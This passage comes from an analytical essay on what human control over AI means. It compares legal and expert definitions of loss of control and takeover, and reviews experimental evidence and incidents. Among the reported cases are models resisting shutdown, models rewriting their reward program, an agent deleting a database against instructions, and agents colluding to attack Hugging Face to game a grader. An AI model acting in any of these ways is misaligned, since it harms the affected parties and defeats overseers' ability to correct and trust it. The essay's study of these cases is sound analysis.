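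Passengers also delegate on different terms. A passenger who tells the car to take her wherever it thinks best, and who can change her mind at any time, has set a broad goal and given up control over the details. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who controls a flock through a dog without directing each sheep. A passenger who can't change her mind has given up control over the broad goal too.

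### Meaningful human control

Keeping a person "in the loop" is a common answer to the fear of losing control, but the person may do nothing useful there. Campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons began to ask for "meaningful human control" instead. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact sense in 2018, with two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system, including the people who work with it, has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A weapon that can't tell a surrendering soldier from an attacking one fails.
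- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system has to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for the results.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. An automatic emergency brake can meet both, although the driver doesn't approve each use. A person's approval also doesn't ensure that a system meets them, and Chin and colleagues describe an incident that shows this. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 massacre in Gwangju, with a slogan that many Koreans thought mocked the country's democracy movement. The company's internal investigation reportedly traced the slogan to an AI tool that someone had asked for a rhyme. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed off without opening the attachments, none mentioned the date, and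 someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

Tracking failed because nothing in the process responded to a fact that almost any Korean adult would have known. Tracing probably failed as well, since no one seems to have both understood what the tool might produce and felt responsible for checking its output. The company fired its chief executive, but blaming someone afterwards doesn't mean anyone had been in control.

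The tracking condition leaves open whose moral reasons should count when the people who design a system disagree with those who use it.

### Whether control is always good

The philosopher Sven Nyholm pointed out in 2022 that we don't think more control is better in general, though most writers on takeover assume it is better for AI. We admire self-control but condemn control over other people, with slavery as the extreme case. If an AI system is an extension of its user's own agency, controlling it resembles self-control and may be good in itself as well as safer.

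A robot that looks and behaves like a human being is a harder case. Nyholm doubts that robots will have minds like ours, but he argues that complete control over such a robot could still be objectionable because it would represent one person's control over another. Leaving the robot uncontrolled might be dangerous, so he advises against building humanlike robots unless there is a strong reason to.

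Daniela Vacek, another philosopher, replied in 2023 that people want considerable control and nobody needs it to be complete. Even a jealous husband doesn't want to decide how often his wife blinks, and a machine would be of little use if we had to direct its every move. Considerable control over another person isn't always wrong. Employers have it over staff and teachers over pupils, within limits that depend on the role. A teacher, for example, may stop a pupil from cheating but may not choose the pupil's friends.

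Vacek's reply weakens the dilemma, but the comparison with employees and pupils is incomplete. Employees agree to their jobs and can leave, and pupils grow up. A robot with a mind would have neither protection unless people gave it one. For a machine without a mind, Nyholm's worry is about symbolism, which seems minor compared with being able to stop something dangerous.

Their argument is about whether people *should* control AI, but it can also affect whether they *will*. If many people came to believe that controlling AI was like owning slaves, they might give up control they could have kept.

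### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government shows why it matters who is meant to be in control. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the government under contracts that prohibited some uses. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company demanded assurances that the government wouldn't use its AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or deploy autonomous weapons. The government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk.

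Anthropic challenged the designation, and on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the company by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had excluded Claude after the company refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. In the central passage, he wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national-security functions that the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

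The passage is about a reasonable fear, and doesn't say that Anthropic had tampered with anything. It also moves from control through a contract, which is where the dispute began, to control through training, which was the source of the danger the judges accepted. A contract controls a customer through rules that the customer can read and a court can enforce. Training controls what the model itself will do, and the customer may not find out until the model refuses a task.

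CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology industry association, warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic had also challenged a parallel designation in California, and Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that it won most of that case. Huamani writes that the judge there found the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. The two designations rest on different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so one ruling doesn't cancel the other. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the appeals ruling still stood.

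Both sides in this case wanted AI under human control, and each saw the other as the threat to it. Nobody accused Claude of escaping control. Anthropic's ability to shape its models is a safeguard if the danger is a government that spies on its citizens. A general who needs a system to work in wartime would see the same ability as a way for the supplier to shut it off. The people the government might watch also have an interest in who controls AI, but they signed no contract and can't retrain a model, so they have to rely on the company, the courts or their votes.

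### Gaining and losing control separately

Uuk and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by studying control from the developer's point of view. They ask whether developers can still reliably predict or steer what a system does. They say a system aligned with its developers will remain controllable, and one that isn't might still be controllable if the safety measures around it are good enough.

This choice makes sense for their purpose, but the results don't carry over to anyone else. For example, the general in the Anthropic dispute could regard a model perfectly aligned with its developer as out of control. The table lists some other ways one party's control can change without a matching change in the others'.

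| What happens | Who gains control | Who loses it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains its model to refuse surveillance work | The developer, over what its customers do | An agency that wants the work done |
| The government stops using that model | The government, which no longer depends on the developer | The developer, and officials who relied on the model |
| A developer publishes a model for anyone to download and modify | Users | The developer, which can't recall the copies, and governments that want to restrict them |
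| A president uses obedient AI to cancel an election | The president | Citizens |
| A fault at an AI company stops work at thousands of businesses | Nobody | The businesses and their customers |
| A model successfully resists retraining and shutdown | The AI, if it has goals of its own | The developer first, and perhaps everyone else later |

The president's case matters because every AI system in it does exactly what its user asks. A president who wants to cancel an election today needs officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and always obeyed, that obstacle would be gone. This wouldn't be an AI takeover, because a human would hold the power, but keeping AI under human control would not have protected the citizens.

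When a model has been published, "we can control AI" might refer to the developer's own copy or to modified copies elsewhere. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that controlling every advanced AI system is impossible, even if someone builds one that is provably safe, because anyone who gets the program can remove its safety features and distribute the altered version. The argument doesn't prove this, since it assumes that someone will get a copy and that nobody can stop it from spreading. But it does show that a developer can have excellent control over the model on its own computers and none over a modified copy elsewhere.

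Humanity is the hardest case, because it has no government and can't give an order. Chin and colleagues still think it can be in control of some things, and their best example is the ozone layer. Scientists noticed that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. No single person or state was in charge, but people as a whole found out about a problem, decided what to do and did it. Anyone who claims that humanity will keep control of AI should describe a similar process, including who would notice a problem and who could act on it.

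### Filling in the blanks

Most of the ambiguity disappears if a person who makes a claim about control first completes this sentence:

> ______ can get ______ to ______, at least ______ times out of ______, even if ______.

The blanks ask who has control, over what, towards which goal, how reliably and in what circumstances. "AI will stay under human control" might then become any of these:

- The developer can get its newest model to stop work within a minute, at least 999 times out of 1,000, even if the model is in the middle of a task.
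- The US government can get every company in the country to shut down a given model within a day, at least 9 times out of 10, even if the companies would lose billions.
- Voters can get their government to stop using AI for surveillance, at least 1 time out of 2, even if the officials in charge want to continue.

Someone could believe the first claim and doubt the other two. The three claims also need different evidence. Engineers can test the first now, while the third depends mostly on courts and elections.

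People most often leave out the last part of the claim, the conditions under which control has to hold. Suppose a model obeys 999 of every 1,000 orders, and the one it refuses is always the order to shut down for good. A model that misunderstands one order in 1,000, such as a request to book a flight, has the same 99.9% obedience rate. The claim has to end with "even if the model would do better at its task by refusing" to distinguish the two.

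## Setting the threshold for loss of control and takeover

A road-safety engineer would say that a driver who skids on ice and recovers two seconds later has lost control of the car. Some writers on AI use a stricter definition, under which people lose control only when they have no way of getting it back. In Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for a common definition that officials could use, but found none in writing about AI or in aviation, defence or nuclear power.

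Laws and official reports already use the phrase "loss of control", so people who agree on every fact about an incident can still disagree about whether a company has to report it.

Some of the disagreement is about whether loss of control is a danger or a harm. Engineers who study accidents call an unsafe state a hazard and the damage it leads to a loss. An unlocked bank vault is a hazard even if nobody robs it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) write in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that most writers treat loss of control over AI as a hazard, but some consider it a harm in itself. Some lawmakers count an event as loss of control only once someone gets hurt.

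### The definitions in force or in wide use

The *International AI Safety Report* has the widest official backing. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The 2025 edition defined loss of control as general-purpose AI coming to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible" (quoted in Gruetzemacher, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026).

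The two wordings can give opposite answers because the 2025 definition depends on whether people know how to regain control, while the 2026 definition depends on how costly regaining it would actually be. Suppose an AI system escapes on Monday and nobody knows how to stop it, but on Wednesday an engineer finds a simple fix. The 2025 definition applied on Monday, because there was no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 definition never applied, because regaining control was not extremely costly, although nobody could have known that on Monday. Now suppose everyone knows that the only way to stop the system is to turn off a country's electricity for a month. The path is clear but extremely costly, so only the 2026 definition applies.

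The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had over 100 contributors from 13 countries, keeps the phrase "no clear path" from the 2025 version. However, the 2025 version described "advanced AI systems such as AGI", and the new one mentions only advanced AI systems. Under the new wording, people can judge whether control has been lost without first settling whether AGI has arrived.

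Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to comply with part of the AI Act. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, loss of control is one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models agree to assess. Loss of control covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This includes losses that are easy to recover from, because irreversibility only adds to the case for treating a risk as serious.

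The word "or" makes this definition broad. Developers can't shut down other people's copies of a published model, so the definition, read literally, might cover every popular downloadable model, depending on which humans it refers to. The Code limits this by requiring a significant effect on the EU market and by using the likelihood and severity of the harm to settle doubtful cases.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, as scheduled (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It does not define "loss of control." According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious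 injury.

One broken wrist could therefore be enough to trigger this clause, but a model that copied itself onto a stranger's server and hurt nobody would fall outside it. The developer might still have to report the model under another clause if it had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The bill's drafters had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident from hazards to events that actually cause harm.

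In a report on emergency planning that Stix and colleagues quote, the research organisation RAND defines loss of control as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. People can have oversight without control, or the reverse. A bank whose staff stop checking an AI system's loan decisions has lost oversight, but it still has control if they can start checking again tomorrow and reverse the bad decisions. Engineers who watch every step of a runaway system but can't stop it have oversight and no control. Although RAND's wording refers to oversight, it is close to describing control, because it requires that oversight fail to constrain the system.

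| Definition | Must recovery be impossible or unclear? | How capable must the AI be? | What fails? | Must the AI act against people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Unclear | General-purpose | Control | No |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Impossible or extremely costly | General-purpose | Control | No |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Unclear | "Advanced" | Control | No, people can give control up |
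| EU Code of Practice | No | Among the most advanced models | Control | No, though deception is one possible cause |
| California's SB 53 | No, but someone must get hurt | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Control, undefined | No |
| RAND | No | Autonomous and general-purpose | Oversight | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | No | Any AI system | Either | No, disobedience is enough |

None of the seven requires superintelligence or an AI that turns against people. Someone who calls loss of control science fiction on the grounds that machines will never rebel is using a much narrower definition than any of these.

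### A bill that would count any disobedience

The last row of the table covers the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which makes something a "loss-of-control scenario". The first is behaving contrary to instructions or programming, which a chatbot does if it writes 120 words when a user asked for 100.

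On its plain wording, the list requires harm to humanity only for the seventh kind, unpredictable behaviour. A lawyer could argue that the requirement covers all seven, because the seventh item begins with "otherwise", which suggests that the first six are also ways of being harmful.

The list also refers to "human designers or operators" as if they always agreed, but they disagreed in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Suppose an agency orders a model to carry out surveillance that its developer's rules prohibit. The model behaves contrary to its operator's instructions if it refuses and deviates from its designer's rules if it obeys, so under the bill, people have lost control either way.

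The practical damage would be limited, because the bill doesn't punish anyone for a loss-of-control scenario. It would have the Department of Energy test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and estimate how likely such scenarios are. It would fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part or for releasing a model without complying. But if the testers took the wording literally, they would have to report that every model was almost certain to cause a loss-of-control scenario, and Congress would not learn which ones were dangerous.

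### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues suggest replacing the single threshold with three degrees:

- **Deviation.** The AI causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can easily contain it. One coding agent deleted a company's entire live database after its user had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without asking, when the user had only wanted to know the cheapest option.
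- **Bounded loss of control.** The harm is great, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible. In one scenario from the literature, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the systems offline, although the AI resists.
- **Strict loss of control.** The harm is as severe as possible and permanent. The main example is human extinction.

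The degrees depend on severity and persistence. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more harm and to stop the harm it has already started. For example, switching off an AI that has released a virus doesn't stop the virus.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 publications to see what researchers usually mean by loss of control. They found 40 detailed scenarios that fitted the definition in at least one of four documents: the EU Code, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, and the 2025 versions of the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. They kept the 12 whose economic cost they could estimate. Four were about extinction, two about attacks on critical infrastructure, two about engineered pandemics, and one each about a war, a cyberattack, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people. They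 classed the four extinction scenarios as strict loss of control, the other eight as bounded, and none as deviations.

They placed each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

On this scale, a tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The line between deviation and bounded loss is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. Stix and colleagues got this figure by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 US government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national event. The least costly of the 12 scenarios cost $30 billion and scores 71. Extinction, at $550 trillion, scores 100.

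Economic cost is a convenient measure because researchers have already estimated it for blackouts, wars and pandemics. But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes of their graph, severity and persistence. Suppose a trading program loses $20 billion in ten minutes before someone switches it off, and another system costs $20 billion over 20 years because nobody can get rid of it. Both score 70 on both axes, although people regain control of the first almost at once and never regain it over the second. Stix and colleagues argue that disasters that last longer usually cost more. That is true of blackouts, but cost still doesn't measure how long people were unable to stop something.

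Measuring by economic cost can also miss a loss of control entirely. If AI systems permanently took over government and this made the economy grow faster, the cost would be negative, which the formula cannot score. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is too uncertain for their method. They also note that extinction was easier to price than anything else, which may have made it more prominent among the 12.

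They conclude from the gap at the bottom of the graph that "loss of control" doesn't cover events costing less than $1.4 billion. This inference is weak because people who write detailed scenarios about AI choose disasters over minor events such as an unwanted grocery order. The definition in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, one of the four they used to select scenarios, clearly covers small events. They argue more convincingly that the EU Code's definition excludes them, since a deleted database could hardly have a significant effect on the EU market.

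Officials can still use the three degrees to judge how bad an event was, or would be, but the degrees mostly rank outcomes. An AI that nobody can switch off but that has so far done no damage does not even count as a deviation, though it may be more dangerous than the trading program.

### Active and passive loss

The 2025 International AI Safety Report separates active from passive loss of control. In active loss, an AI system undermines human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. In passive loss, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, perhaps because the system is too fast or complicated to follow, or because they think checking it is a waste of money.

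The same system can be involved in both passive and active loss of control. If a company stops reading its AI agents' logs to save time, it loses control passively. If one of the agents then learns that nobody reads the logs and starts doing things it would previously have hidden, the loss has become active. But passive loss doesn't have to lead to active loss, and it can happen with an AI that has no goals.

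The Singapore Consensus adds a case that fits neither description well, in which people deliberately release AI systems that run by themselves. It mentions existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay for the computers they run on, and reports a fear among scientists that some AI systems could soon behave like an invasive species on the internet. The owner of such a system gives up control on purpose, and makes that choice for everyone else who uses the network. The system doesn't have to escape, and nobody has neglected to supervise it.

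Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes *adversarial* loss, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from *accidental* loss, in which humans lose control for structural reasons, because the two need different responses. For accidental loss he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. An adversary would adapt to a fixed rule, so for adversarial loss he recommends a planned series of increasingly drastic measures.

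### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known account of passive loss on a large scale is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They start from the question of why institutions serve people at all. Laws and elections are part of the answer, but institutions have also always needed people to keep them running. If AI takes over the work, that need disappears. They describe this in three areas:

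- **The economy.** Companies pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does most of the work, less of the money passes through human hands, and companies have less reason to care what people want.
- **Culture.** Until now, people have written the stories, made the arguments and decided which ones to pass on. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and increasingly respond to one another, ideas can spread widely without being good for people.
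- **The state.** Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that gets £90 of every £100 from people's earnings can't ignore a general strike. A government that gets £5 from earnings and the rest from AI companies can.

Changes in one area encourage changes in the others. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and persuasion, which weakens the laws that might have slowed them. A firm or country that refuses to replace people with AI may fall behind those that do replace them. This can happen even if no AI seeks power and every system does exactly what its owner asks.

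One objection is that many people already live well without anyone needing their labour. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments treat them generously because they vote. So legal rights can protect people who have lost their economic importance. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners depend on other humans, including officials who count the votes, judges who enforce the results and soldiers who don't overthrow the government. The worry is about a world in which AI has replaced all of these people at once. No society has tried this, so it is hard to say who is right. The answer depends largely on whether rights that people secure while they are needed will last after they are not.

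Even a low threshold can miss gradual disempowerment. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers a chatbot that writes 20 words too many, but not a society that comes to depend on obedient AI systems, because none of those systems has broken a rule or exceeded its purpose. The bill does have a separate category for serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes gradual disempowerment, because the deaths or damage must come from a single incident. The Singapore Consensus is the exception, since it explicitly includes such gradual changes.

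Gruetzemacher also counts gradual disempowerment as a form of accidental loss of control, but a circuit-breaker is a poor remedy for it. A stock exchange can halt trading for 15 minutes because the traders will still know how to trade afterwards. If a hospital has relied on AI for 30 years, switching the AI off may leave nobody who can run the hospital. There is also no obvious moment for the breaker to trip.

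Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power to AI: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. An AI could dominate a national parliament, for example, by threatening to cut off the country's water unless members voted as instructed. It could incapacitate the parliament by killing the members or making it impossible for them to meet. The parliament would be disenfranchised if it went on debating and voting as before while AI systems elsewhere made all the decisions that mattered. Gradual disempowerment mostly resembles disenfranchisement. People who think only of domination and incapacitation might not notice this loss of power, because the parliament would still be sitting and nobody would be threatening it.

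### What makes it a takeover

In a takeover, AI systems hold the decisive power over humanity's future, against human wishes. This differs from loss of control, which can happen without any AI gaining power.

| What happens | Have people lost control? | Is it a takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a database, then stops when told to | Only by the lowest thresholds | No |
| An AI copies itself to thousands of computers and nobody can remove it, but it only earns enough to pay for them | Yes, of that system | No, it has no decisive power |
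| An AI helps to design a virus that accidentally kills everyone | Yes, permanently | No, since no AI ends up in charge |
| Nobody can run the economy or government without AI any more, and most people are happy with that | Yes, passively | Not while people are content |
| The same, but people want to take back power and fail | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems seize the power stations and armies | Yes, actively | Yes, if people can't take them back |

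The third row shows that extinction and takeover are separate outcomes. A takeover could also leave everyone alive and fairly comfortable. Gruetzemacher similarly thinks that if control can't be regained, extinction won't always follow, but whatever future does follow will be locked in.

Writers disagree about whether a takeover has to be fast. Barrett and colleagues contrast *decisive* loss of control, an "overt and quick takeover", with *accumulative* loss, in which threats and weaknesses build up over years until something triggers a collapse. The definition used here depends only on the outcome, so a takeover could take 50 years. People who call gradual disempowerment a kind of takeover and people who call it an alternative to takeover may well disagree only about the word.

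The phrase "against human wishes" again raises the problem of people who have learned to want less. The people in the fourth row of the table might be content only because AI-written news has persuaded them to be. No AI holds decisive power if they could still remove the AI systems after changing their minds. If they couldn't, their contentment is the only reason the situation doesn't count as a takeover, and someone estimating the risk should probably count that case separately instead of treating it as safe.

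### What a low or high threshold costs

A low threshold makes serious faults hard to find among ordinary ones. Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a day and disobey an instruction in one of every 10,000. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal wording, that is 100 loss-of-control scenarios a day, or 36,500 a year. If one of those is the start of something serious, an official who reads all the reports will also read 36,499 false alarms. Stix and colleagues worry that this kind of "crying wolf" could make people sceptical of the whole idea.

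A high threshold, by contrast, can be met too late for anyone to respond. An event meets the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition only once regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That definition works well for describing the outcome governments should plan for, which is how Gruetzemacher uses it, but it would be useless as an alarm. SB 53's injury clause also takes effect late, because a developer doesn't have to report under it until someone has been hurt.

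The right threshold depends on what people will do when an event crosses it. Let C be the cost of a response, L the harm it would prevent if the danger is real, and p the chance that the danger is real. Responding is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C ÷ L

Suppose the danger, if real, would do 10,000 units of harm. Isolating one model for a day does 1 unit of harm, so it is justified if the chance of real danger is above 0.01%. Disconnecting a country's networks might do 500 units, which requires a chance above 5%. The most drastic measures Gruetzemacher considers include shutting down power supplies, which he accepts could endanger billions of lives. If that does 4,000 units of harm, the chance must be above 40%. These thresholds are too far apart for a single definition to trigger all three responses.

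This is a good reason to prefer a series of warning levels. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control as a state in which an AI system's operator can no longer prevent, limit or reverse unwanted outcomes. They then propose a scale for the approach to it, based on signs such as deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without permission:

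| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs anywhere |
| 1 | Signs in research only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has fundamentally failed, corrections don't work, and harm is widespread |

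On this scale, the deleted database would be worth recording even if no one called it a loss of control. Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control, but they agree that some may be early warnings of something worse.

The scale has a flaw, though, because the middle levels depend on the number of incidents. If companies run ten times as many AI agents next year, they should expect about ten times as many incidents even if the agents are no more dangerous. Closer scrutiny would also uncover more incidents. Counting incidents per million tasks would correct for the increase in use but not for the closer scrutiny.

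Warning levels based on incidents also work much better for active loss than for passive loss. A ministry whose staff slowly forget how to work without AI may never have an incident to report. To find out how dependent it has become, it would have to switch the system off for a day and see what its staff could still do. If they managed, it could try a week. The longest period the ministry could work without the system would be a rough measure of how much control it still had. Officials could set a minimum for that period well before the ministry needed to work without AI.

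## Judging whether an experiment or an incident shows loss of control

Most evidence cited about loss of control comes from experiments on AI models. In 2026 Uuk and colleagues published a structured review of how good that evidence is. They chose 19 studies from 2024 and 2025 and graded what each shows about eight properties that might help a system escape its developers' control. The less familiar properties are autonomous replication (copying itself and keeping the copies running), goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training, like the program that ran past the coin) and situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in).

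### Grading the experiments

The reviewers asked three questions about each study:

- **Construct validity.** Does the test measure the property, or something that only looks like it?
- **Content validity.** Does it cover the whole property or just a part?
- **External validity.** Would the result carry over to real use?

One of the 19 studies, by Lynch and colleagues (2025), tested 16 models in invented crises, and some acted to avoid being shut down. But the scenario left them no way to go on pursuing their goal except a harmful act, so they may just have been solving the problem they were given. Some reasoned about what was good for the organisation, not about their own survival. The test also covered only sudden threats, not slower methods such as building up resources. The reviewers marked the study "proceed with caution" on all three counts.

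On each count, a study could also score "reasonable" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, two or three "reasonable" scores made it strong, and anything less made it weak. Strong evidence for a property made it "highly plausible" and weak evidence made it "weakly plausible", with matching grades of "implausible" for evidence against it. Some studies bore on several properties, so there were 25 assessments. Uuk and colleagues also worked out how stricter or more lenient scoring would change the verdicts.

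| Property | Assessments for and against | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
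| Reward hacking | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity, so a study could count as strong only if it was rated "reasonable" on both of the other criteria. Only one was, an experiment by Phuong and colleagues that found evidence against situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues suspect that nobody could responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties. If so, the experimental evidence might stay weak however dangerous the models became.

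Situational awareness is the only property for which the conclusion reverses depending on how it is scored. In some studies, models recognised that they were being tested, but they may have memorised public test questions. In others, models failed to predict or describe their own behaviour. These results conflict partly because "situational awareness" covers both noticing a test and understanding one's own workings. Noticing a test matters more for judging takeover risk, because a model that can do it could behave well only when someone is checking, even if it doesn't understand its own workings.

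The two studies of autonomous replication may not contradict each other either. Pan and colleagues found evidence that models could copy themselves, though they didn't show the whole process from start to finish. Black and colleagues tested the separate skills that replication would need and concluded that models fell short. Neither study showed a model surviving on its own for long while finding money and computers and avoiding detection. Under the reviewers' rules, this disagreement means that replication is graded "speculative", the same grade as a property that nobody has tested properly.

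### What "weakly plausible" means

Uuk and colleagues conclude from the evidence that loss of control is "weakly plausible". They stress that this term describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. It would therefore be a mistake to quote it as meaning "unlikely". For example, a rumour that a bridge is about to fall is weak evidence, but the bridge may still be very likely to fall. A thorough inspection, on the other hand, could give strong evidence that the chance of a fall is only one in a million.

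A low rate of misbehavior is different from weak evidence about it, and a study of reward hacking by Denison and colleagues (2024) has both. They trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote the program that calculated their reward, which nobody had trained them to do. The models did this in fewer than 1% of trials, and further training against cheating did not eliminate it. Because the evidence is weak, better evidence might show a rate of 0.01% or 20% in real use.

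The overall verdict summarises eight separate verdicts, one for each property, and the reviewers don't claim to know how the properties combine. They took the properties from theories that treat them as necessary for loss of control. If all eight were necessary, the overall case could be no stronger than the weakest individual case, which is the one for situational awareness, and the overall verdict should have been "weakly implausible". But not all eight seem necessary, since a system could surely escape its developers without being persuasive.

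The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results because experiments in which nothing happens get little attention. They acknowledge this and point out that even a selection tilted towards alarming results produced only weak evidence. However, they searched only until August 2025 and covered models released up to the middle of that year. Those models were much worse at long tasks than the AI agents of late 2026.

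### How the definition shaped the verdict

Uuk and colleagues start by defining loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system, which is a low threshold. The coding agent that deleted a company's database arguably met it, and 19 studies aren't needed to show that such incidents happen.

But the reviewers then narrowed the question to systems that seek power and resist correction without anyone intending them to, which is why their list includes self-preservation and deception. They left out systems that are merely unpredictable and all passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising real oversight. "Weakly plausible" therefore describes the evidence for only one of the several routes to loss of control that their original definition covers.

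A review of passive loss of control would need quite different studies, perhaps of how often doctors overrule an AI system they believe is wrong. Some of this evidence could be much stronger, because researchers can observe real hospitals without releasing a dangerous system. The existing verdict doesn't count against the idea of gradual disempowerment, because the review didn't examine that idea.

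The reviewers also focused on what models can do, because there was less research on what models tend to do. The reviewers didn't ask whether safeguards would stop the models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, which no responsible researcher would have set up as an experiment. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities, with fewer safeguards than it uses for its products, and had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automatic grader would score their work, so that they could pass tasks that many of them could not honestly complete. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the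 next day. Some agents went on to break into more of OpenAI's own systems until a security alert on 19 July, when the company began to stop the tests.

This account comes from two reports published on 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is by outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety organisation Redwood Research.

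The agents' persistence is the most striking part. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents kept looking for new methods as earlier ones failed. Their persistence gained them nothing, because they had misunderstood how the grader worked and could have got their marks days earlier.

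The incident also bears on whether a machine that understands what people mean will act on it, a question left open by the debate between Russell and Mitchell. Understanding affected what some agents did, but it was far from ensuring that they all acted on it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, because they expected the results to be useful and were inclined to help other agents. One agent noted that it had been told to attack the assigned target, not an outside company. It hesitated, then went ahead when another agent gave it permission. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

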